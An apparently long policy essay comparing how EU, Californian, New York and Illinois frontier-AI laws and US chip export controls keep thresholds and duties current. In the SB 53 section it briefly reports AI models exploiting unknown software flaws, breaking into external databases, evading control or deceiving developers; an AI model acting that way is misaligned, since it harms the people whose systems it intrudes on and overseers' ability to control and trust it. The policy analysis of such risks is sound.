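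Risk management shows how the layers work. The Act requires providers of upper-tier models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Commitment 8 of the code sets out how a company should organize this work, with separate responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that it is managed properly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment and offers a detailed checklist, based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. If the checklist proves wrong, the Commission can replace it without changing the code, and the code can be revised without amending the Act.

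This flexibility reduces legal certainty. The October report interprets one commitment in the voluntary code as lawyers interpret statutes, by considering its wording, context and purpose. Signatories evidently need such help to know what they have promised. Experts can revise the code faster than Parliament can amend a law, but a company may decline to sign the new version. The code can therefore stay current only as long as the main developers prefer signing it to proving compliance on their own.

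Harmonised standards would carry more weight than the code because only they give a company a legal presumption that it complies, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had still not requested any for general-purpose models. Given how slowly those bodies have worked on the rest of the Act, the code may remain the main guide for years.

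### What comes up for review

Lawmakers also scheduled reviews of the Act in Article 112 (European Commission online text). The yearly reviews do not cover the compute threshold. The table lists the main review duties as they stood before the 2026 amendments, along with the parts of the regime that have no fixed review date.

| Part of the regime | Who can change it | When a review is due |
|---|---|---|
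| 10^25 threshold | Commission, by delegated act | No date of its own; "when necessary" |
| High-risk uses within the existing areas of Annex III | Commission, by delegated act | Every year |
| Banned practices in Article 5 | Parliament and Council | Every year |
| New areas of high-risk use | Parliament and Council | By August 2028, then every four years |
| The Act as a whole | Parliament and Council | By August 2029, then every four years |
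| Guidelines | Commission | No date in the Act |
| Code of practice | AI Office, working with experts and companies | No date in the Act |

The timetable seems backwards because the compute threshold, which goes out of date fastest, has no yearly review. The Commission must review the lists that cover social scoring and recruitment software every year and report its findings to Parliament and the Council, even though these uses change slowly compared with frontier training runs. It doesn't have to review the threshold until the general review of 2029, unless it decides to act sooner. California has the opposite weakness, since its agency must review its definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Adding the threshold to the yearly review would have taken the EU very little effort and would have made it harder to leave the question unsettled for fifteen months.

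Even where the Act requires a yearly review, changes can be made another way. In 2026 Parliament and the Council banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They added the bans to a bill on other matters, and public alarm got them passed sooner than the yearly review would have. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but criticises legislators for rushing the bans through the wrong process when Article 112 already provided a proper one. The new law's preamble mentions the review duty but justifies the bans mainly by the spread of nudification apps.

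### The Digital Omnibus and the rules that weren't ready

Those bans were part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation 2026/1744, which mostly concerns the oldest part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses. It delayed the rules for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules were at the centre of the 2021 proposal, and they will first apply more than six and a half years after the Commission wrote them.

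The legislators attributed the postponement to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and testing arrangements they needed. New technology had little to do with it. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliamentary Research Service lists the rest as still under development.

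Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, argues that the debate has blamed the standards too much. They are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, so the law could have applied without them. But it could not work without national authorities to enforce it, and many governments had not finished setting these up. She therefore considers the member states' delays the more important cause. That seems right legally, but in practice a small company without a standard has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, and it might well prefer to wait.

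The rules for general-purpose models were added to the Act after the high-risk rules but applied before them. They needed one enforcer, the AI Office, instead of authorities in 27 countries, and a code that experts could finish in under a year. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a few dozen large companies are much easier to regulate than every employer and hospital supplier in Europe. But it suggests that the high-risk rules were delayed more by the number of institutions that must be ready than by the speed of the technology. A faster way to change definitions would not have made those rules apply any sooner.

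The Omnibus also shows how quickly the EU can amend a statute when it wants to. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal. The Commission was already considering the compute threshold before it proposed the Omnibus and was still considering it when the Omnibus took effect, although it could have changed the threshold without new legislation. Parliament and the Council could also have changed the threshold while they were amending the Act, but they didn't.

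This is part of Raposo's criticism. She thinks the Omnibus changed dates when the real problems lie in the Act's design. One set of standards has to serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, and too few organizations are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. A company that couldn't comply because no standard existed might still be waiting for one when the new date arrives. She does praise the ban on nudification apps, because legislators found a specific gap and closed it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* also criticizes the postponement, arguing that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening a law whose safeguards had not yet begun to apply. Both would have preferred the EU to spend the time fixing what was missing, though Raposo wants a lighter law and AlgorithmWatch does not.

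The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start to apply a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those the actual start dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the start dates do not depend on the standards being published, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

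There is a good case for fixed dates. Companies can plan and budget for them, which they can't do for a future Commission decision. Tying the law's start to the standards would also have given influence over the timing to the committees that write them, where many of the experts work for companies the law will bind. A committee has more reason to finish its standards if it knows the law will start without them. But the original dates were fixed too, and legislators moved them less than a week before the first one. Companies therefore have some grounds to doubt the new dates, especially if most standards are still missing in late 2027.

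Even a temporary postponement has permanent effects, because the high-risk rules generally don't cover a system that was already on the market when they began to apply, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. But a recruitment tool that a private company starts selling in November 2027, and never changes significantly, can stay outside the high-risk rules for as long as anyone uses it. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale.

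## California, New York and Illinois: a fixed threshold with a yearly review

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined a power to change the compute threshold with a yearly deadline for using it. The EU keeps the two separate. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which fixes the threshold in the statute and has a state department advise legislators on whether to change it. New York and Illinois have since copied California's definition of a frontier model.

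### From a power to update to a duty to advise

The final text of *SB 1047* would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update two thresholds by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. One threshold was for training a model and the other was for fine-tuning a model the law already covered. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each regulation before it took effect. The board had seats for the AI industry, the open-source community, and experts in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity, and legislative leaders would have chosen the other four members. No member, including the industry representative, could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

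The bill also required the threshold to cover models that pose a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harms, and it required the agency to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous. Biden's 2023 order gave the Commerce Department no such instruction. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the original threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force, so a delay would not have left a gap in the law. If efficiency tripled every year, a yearly update would have kept the threshold within roughly a factor of three of the right figure.

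This power was a late addition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis lists it among the committee's proposed amendments. It was also narrow, because it did not let the agency change the $100 million cost floor or replace compute with another measure.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. "Adaptability is critical as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy," he wrote, adding that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He didn't mention the yearly updates already in the bill, which would have addressed only part of his complaint. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to cover smaller models, but the cost floor would still have exempted cheap ones.

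SB 53 also leaves out small, dangerous models. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and applies the strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law drops the cost floor and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, which settles one of the accounting disputes. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

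An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis lists the removal of this power among the changes made to satisfy opponents. The law instead requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and to send recommendations to the legislature. Only the legislature can adopt them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out.

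The change had some advantages. The department can recommend replacing compute altogether, or changing the revenue figure, which the Government Operations Agency could not have done under SB 1047. Elected members also make the final decision about who must comply, and their decision is harder to challenge in court. In practice, though, the law steers the department back toward compute, because the department must aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a company can apply before it starts training. A compute threshold meets all three criteria far better than a capability test does.

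SB 53 also changed the purpose of the threshold, which SB 1047 would have tied to how dangerous models are. It asks for definitions that fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and developers with ample resources, so the threshold now follows the leading companies. The department could therefore do its job properly by recommending a higher threshold in the same year that better algorithms made a lower one more appropriate for safety.

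The main drawback is that legislators don't have to act on the report. California's legislature can move faster than Congress. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature. A bill based on the first report could pass by the autumn of 2027, and would normally take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately. Even if legislators act on every report, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it would be three times too high by the time it applied if efficiency triples every year, and nine times too high a year later, when the next amendment could replace it.

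Anyone who proposes a bill to correct the compute figure next year also risks a fight over the rest of the law. While SB 53 was before the legislature, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Still, the European Commission has had the power to update its threshold since 2024 and has not changed it, so a power with no deadline can also go unused. Under California's reporting requirement, someone will at least have to state in writing every year whether the definition still works.

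### Companies write their own rules

An outdated threshold does less harm if the duties it triggers stay current. SB 53 tries to keep them current by leaving most of the detail to the companies. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

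The framework has to cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous models, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models it runs only internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model can carry out a kind of cyberattack that its framework doesn't cover. It can add a threshold and a safeguard that week, without waiting for a legislator or an agency. It must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, and it must review the whole framework at least once a year. If it then breaks its own rules, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, even though no official wrote those rules.

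SB 53 lets large developers decide when a modified model counts as new and needs a fresh transparency report, but it requires them to explain in their frameworks how they make that decision. A fixed legal test for a "substantial modification" would probably become outdated.

A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

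The fullest defense of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. It describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had already called the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

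This is a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because it lets a legislature act before it knows what the right rules are. But it works only if the legislature gets the evidence, and SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Carnegie report mentions models that have exploited unknown software flaws and broken into external databases. A developer would not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed far below a billion dollars, unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. A legislature would want to study these near misses before writing stricter rules, and Singer and colleagues say California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

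One obvious objection is that a regulated company sets its own standard. A detailed framework gives the Attorney General more promises to enforce, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework whenever a safeguard becomes expensive, if it publishes the new version with a justification. Disclosure puts some pressure on the weakest companies, but only if outsiders can compare companies. The Assembly committee warned that the safety documents developers already publish vary so much in detail that some models can look safer than others when they aren't.

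SB 1047 had a different way of staying current. It required developers to take reasonable care and judges to consider whether a company's safety protocol was worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. That standard would have risen automatically as the industry improved, and courts, rather than the companies, would have applied it. The drawback was that a developer might have learned only after an accident that its precautions were inadequate.

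SB 53 also relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives reports, protects employees who disclose serious dangers, and can sue over false statements. But nobody has a routine right to inspect a company, and although a company must describe its use of outside evaluators, it doesn't have to give them any particular access. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report for Newsom introduced "trust but verify", wanted to combine industry expertise with robust ways to check safety claims independently.

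Few people can do that checking. Since working on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, has joined Anthropic.

### New York and Illinois copy the definition

New York began with its own definition. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to changes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the first version and replaced it with a new article that uses California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. The two states now have identical requirements for frameworks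 and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 80 days after its introduction on January 6, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor and legislative leaders had already agreed on the amendment's content, so a contested change would take longer. But it shows that a state can replace a whole frontier statute in less time than BIS needed to draft a reporting rule.

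New York differs from California mainly in the power it gives regulators. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long regulated cybersecurity at banks, can adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". The law firm Wiley says these rules could require developers to report or publish more, for example about what happened after a critical safety incident. California's Office of Emergency Services can do little more by regulation than accept federal reporting standards in place of its own. New York also charges the large developers for the new office's running costs, so the office doesn't depend entirely on the legislature for its budget.

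The New York office can therefore change what companies report, but it probably can't change which companies are covered. Bullock and colleagues explain that a regulation can clarify a definition in a statute but generally can't override it. The thresholds of 10^26 and $500 million are already clear. From January 2028, the office must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, including any updates to the law it recommends.

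| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | Amended RAISE Act (New York, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a covered model | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Who can change the compute figure | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Legislature | Probably only the legislature |
| Yearly duty | Issue an updated threshold, from 2027 | Recommend changes to definitions, from 2027 | Report any recommended updates, from 2028 |
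| Other agency rules | Audit requirements | Acceptance of equivalent federal incident reporting | Any rules needed to implement the law |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required | Not required |

A bill in New York would address the objection that companies set their own standards. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would require the office to adopt minimum standards for company frameworks by July 1, 2028. That would give the public a guaranteed minimum, but the office would have to keep the standards up to date through ordinary rulemaking, which company-written frameworks were supposed to avoid.

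Maldonado notes that Illinois SB 315 also matches California's definition of a frontier model. The placeholder threshold from Biden's order therefore now determines which models the laws of three large states cover. Federal preemption could displace all three laws.

States have good reasons to copy one another's definition. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes how the definitions had started to diverge. New York's original bill counted training costs, while a Michigan bill left out compute and covered anyone who had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. If five or ten more states wrote their own tests, a developer would have to check them all before every training run. A shared definition also makes corrections easier to draft. New York and Illinois legislators can use the California department's yearly report instead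 of commissioning their own, and an amendment that works in one state should fit the others almost word for word.

But each legislature still has to pass that amendment, because the states copied California's number without linking their laws to it. A link would have saved work, though many state constitutions make it hard for a legislature to adopt another state's future amendments in advance. Without a link, it is easier to extend coverage nationwide than to reduce it. If California alone lowers its threshold, every newly covered developer that sells there must comply, and national companies will rarely give up the California market. But if California alone raises it, a company that escapes the California law must still comply in New York and Illinois until those states raise their thresholds too.

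Copying also leaves all three states with the same gap in coverage. If New York had kept its coverage of distilled models, regulators could have compared the two approaches within a year or two and seen which one caught models that mattered. Such comparisons are a common argument for letting states legislate separately. Covering too many models does little harm for now, because a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has only light reporting duties, such as publishing a model's release date, languages and intended uses. The harm from a shared definition comes mainly from dangerous models that none of the three states covers.

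### Private auditors as a way to stay current

Legislators could let private auditors do part of the updating. An auditor can change its tests from one client to the next without publishing a proposal or answering comments. An auditor that works for several developers will also see good practice at one company and can expect it at the others. The state would approve and supervise auditors instead of writing every test itself.

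SB 1047 would have used auditors in this way, under close supervision. From 2026, each developer of a covered model would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the auditing rules annually. SB 53 dropped its own audit requirement, which would have started much later, but Illinois requires annual audits. Under another New York State Senate bill, large developers would hire third-party verifiers to check that they comply with their own frameworks.

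That last arrangement would make companies more honest without improving their standards. A verifier must give a good report to a company that fully follows a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria, and to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically when those stop being true, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. No statute or agency rule for frontier models expires that quickly.

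The most ambitious version is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets, and the government would withdraw the license of any that failed. Officials would have to measure results but would no longer need to keep up with every technical change.

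Two California bills apply parts of this idea. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. AB 1405 provides for a public register on which auditors enroll with the state, and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

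If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors may compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers of mortgage securities gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. SB 813's legal defense would add to this risk, because a certificate would be worth money to a company even if the inspection behind it was poor.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge private regulators by results. This could work for harms that occur often, such as crashes involving self-driving cars, where a lenient regulator's clients would soon have a worse record. It works badly for the catastrophes that the state laws target, because careless and careful auditors would have the same clean record until the first disaster. The government would have to examine the auditors' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise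 it had hoped to leave to the market.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they inspect. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They define four levels of assurance but consider the two highest not yet feasible. Those two include the only level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

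The proposed supervisory body is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's auditor failed to stop one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. The board writes auditing standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve them. In 2003 the board temporarily adopted the accounting profession's existing standards while it prepared its own, but many of the old standards were still in force twenty years later.

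## Chip export controls: rules revised without public comment first

BIS never finished its reporting rule for frontier models, but over the same years it repeatedly revised its export controls on the AI chips that developers use to train and run those models. Between October 2022 and January 2025, it issued six rounds of new or amended chip rules without first publishing any of them as a proposal. If comment periods and lawsuits are what make rules go out of date, these controls should have kept up much better than ordinary regulation.

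### Rules that bind before anyone comments

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 frees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duties to publish a proposal, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect. It also rules out most ordinary lawsuits against export controls, so a chipmaker can't ask a judge to strike one down merely because BIS gave poor reasons. The Act has a slower procedure, with public comment, for emerging technologies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, explains that the bureau skipped this procedure for chipmaking equipment because it urgently needed to counter China.

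The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued most of its chip controls as interim final rules. It released the first on October 7, 2022. Parts of the rule took effect that day and the rest within two weeks, but comments were not due until December 12, a deadline BIS later extended. BIS responded to the comments a year after the rule, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also revised the controls.

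The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rule in response to the 43 comments it received. The first version covered certain listed chips and any other item on the control list that performed as well, and exporters complained that they had to classify each product twice. BIS replaced the vague wording with nine named categories. Later, in response to requests from the public, its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chip factories and packaging companies should check their customers. But exporters had to work with the confusing first version for a year, and a month of comments beforehand would probably have exposed the problem.

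### Designing to the limit

The 2022 rule required a license to send a chip to China if the chip reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for processing performance. BIS calculates this score by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 4,992. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). This speed matters because large training runs spread their work over thousands of chips, and slow links leave chips idle until data arrives from the others.

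A manufacturer could escape the rule by staying under either limit. Nvidia made the A800 by keeping the A100's processing power and cutting its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. It was offering the chip to Chinese customers by early November 2022, a month after the rule. Officials had warned Nvidia in August that the A100 and the newer H100 would need licenses. By March 2023 it had made a similar version of the H100, the H800.

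On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test of link speed, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without this test, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each scored less than 4,800. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) restates the limits, which put a chip with a score of only 1,600 under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92.

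BIS also created a lower band, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes as a gray zone. Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting these chips, and BIS could then require a license. The band started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6 and 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Reports of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, appeared within a month. Its score of about 2,370 and density of about 2.9 put it just below the gray zone, which had given Nvidia a lower limit to design to.

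The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing power but faster memory. A model answering a question often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, so the H20 was better at running models (inference) than its score suggested. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had chosen its measures with training in mind, and the H20's advantage became more important after o1, when developers began to rely more on inference. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate component, but Nvidia could still export the H20 with its memory built in.

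In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speeds. Officials can send such a letter to a single company without publishing a rule.

### From workaround to correction

| Way around the controls | When it appeared | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, with slower links | November 2022 | October 2023 rule | 11 months |
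| H800, with slower links | March 2023 | October 2023 rule | 7 months |
| H20, with less processing power but fast memory | November 2023 | April 2025 letter | 17 months |
| Renting chips in data centers abroad | Known to BIS by October 2023 | November 2026 rule | 37 months |

BIS took about a year to make its first correction, far less than OSHA's average of more than seven years. But BIS was still much slower than the company it was trying to restrict. Nvidia had a new design on offer or in the news about a month after each of the first two rules.

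The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to wait for a public comment period, so most of the delay had other causes. Some of it came from consultation that would ordinarily have happened before the rule was issued. After October 2022, BIS worked extensively with its industry advisory committees to revise the chip limits. Skipping public comment got the first rule out sooner, but BIS still had to learn from industry how to improve it.

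The rental loophole took longest to address, although a commenter on the 2022 rule had warned that Chinese customers could send their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it was also concerned and asked the public for ideas. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was a top customer of several American cloud companies, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centers in a few years.

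BIS finally released a rule on November 16, 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to a company based in China or another listed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

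Doubts about BIS's authority probably caused part of this three-year delay. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised cloud companies that selling computing power was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The government was also divided. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. An exemption from public comment does not resolve doubts about an agency's authority or divisions within the government.

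### A limit that followed the best open model

The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS released on January 13, 2025, covered AI models as well as chips. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies, and capped the computing power that most other countries could import from 2025 to 2027. It also required a license to export the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. BIS would normally refuse a license for countries outside the allied group.

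BIS left smaller models alone because companies around the world already had models of that kind, and controlling American ones would have achieved little. The same reasoning led it to let the limit rise. The regulation exempted any model trained with fewer operations than developers would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best model with published weights. The number could not fall when algorithms improved. If N is the number of operations needed to match the best open model, the limit worked roughly like this:

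limit = the larger of 10^26 and the highest value N has reached so far

Suppose a company published the weights of a model that would take others 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The limit would rise to that figure, and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a license. If better methods later cut the compute needed to match the open model to 10^26 operations, the limit would stay at 3 × 10^26, so exporters would keep an exemption they had relied on.

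BIS could have applied each new figure without amending the regulation. A company could classify its own model using BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to decide. But each time, someone still had to choose the benchmarks, decide which open model was best, and estimate how much compute was needed to match it.

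It also had a flaw, because the limit adjusted if open developers caught up by using more compute, but not if they found better methods. In explaining the rule, BIS promised to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the regulation compared training operations instead. A week after BIS released the rule, DeepSeek published R1, an open reasoning model built on V3, which had taken only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. If R1 was the best open model, N was far below 10^26 and the limit would not have moved. A closed model that was worse than R1 but had taken 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train would still have needed a license.

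A limit that can only rise makes sense for exports, since nobody needs to steal a closed model if a better one is free to download. But it would be a poor trigger for a safety law, because an open model that could help make a biological weapon would raise the limit and could exempt closed models with the same ability.

The rule handled distillation better than the state laws do. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A small model trained on the outputs of a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train could therefore exceed the limit, even if its own training took only 10^25.

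BIS had set May 15, 2025 as both the compliance date for most of the Diffusion Rule and the deadline for comments. Two days before that date, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS named no replacement. The agency formally rescinded the rule eighteen months later, as part of the rule on renting chips. Because BIS could issue and drop the Diffusion Rule without first publishing a proposal, the rule had little of the protection that slow procedure gives to ordinary rules.

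### The case for speed and the complaints about it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's best argument for acting without notice is that buyers could use the delay to stockpile. It said that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese companies time to buy chipmaking equipment and store parts for supercomputers. In 2023 it allowed 30 days before most of the revised controls took effect, but within a week officials told Nvidia that the restrictions on its chips applied immediately.

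Industry groups accepted that some emergencies leave no time for consultation, but wanted BIS to talk to companies first whenever it could. One commenter said BIS had always done so until recently. BIS disagreed, saying it had issued most rules in final or interim form before an earlier reform, and had published proposals during that reform because the items concerned were already under other controls. Another commenter said BIS staff had not seemed ready to explain the 2022 rule when it was released. *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022), by export lawyers at ArentFox Schiff, predicted "total chaos for a while".

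Companies have more reason to complain about the reversals since 2025. After the April letter, Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 chips it had made or ordered. In July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licenses after all. In December it agreed to let the company sell approved Chinese customers the H200, whose processing score is nearly seven times the H20's.

The rule for the H200 (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on January 15, 2026, the day it was published. BIS would now consider applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they met several conditions. For example, a chip's sales to China could not exceed half its US sales, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. BIS issued this as a final rule and did not ask for comments, even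 afterward. But the rule relaxed the controls, so BIS did not need to hurry to prevent stockpiling.

The new rule does deal with the problem of chips designed to the limit. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a new Nvidia chip built for China to score 20,900 wouldn't qualify. BIS fitted the limit to existing chips. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, scores about 20,900. The drawback is that BIS will have to revise the rule before newer chips can qualify.

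Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

The November 2026 rule on renting was even harder to predict. BIS now says that renting restricted chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, because a rule issued that month banned exports "for an entity" based in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), by a trade lawyer, mocks this claim, since the 2023 rule didn't mention rentals and many companies had assumed they were legal. Operators already serving these customers have 90 days to get a license, but if BIS is right about the old rule, they may have been breaking the law for three years.

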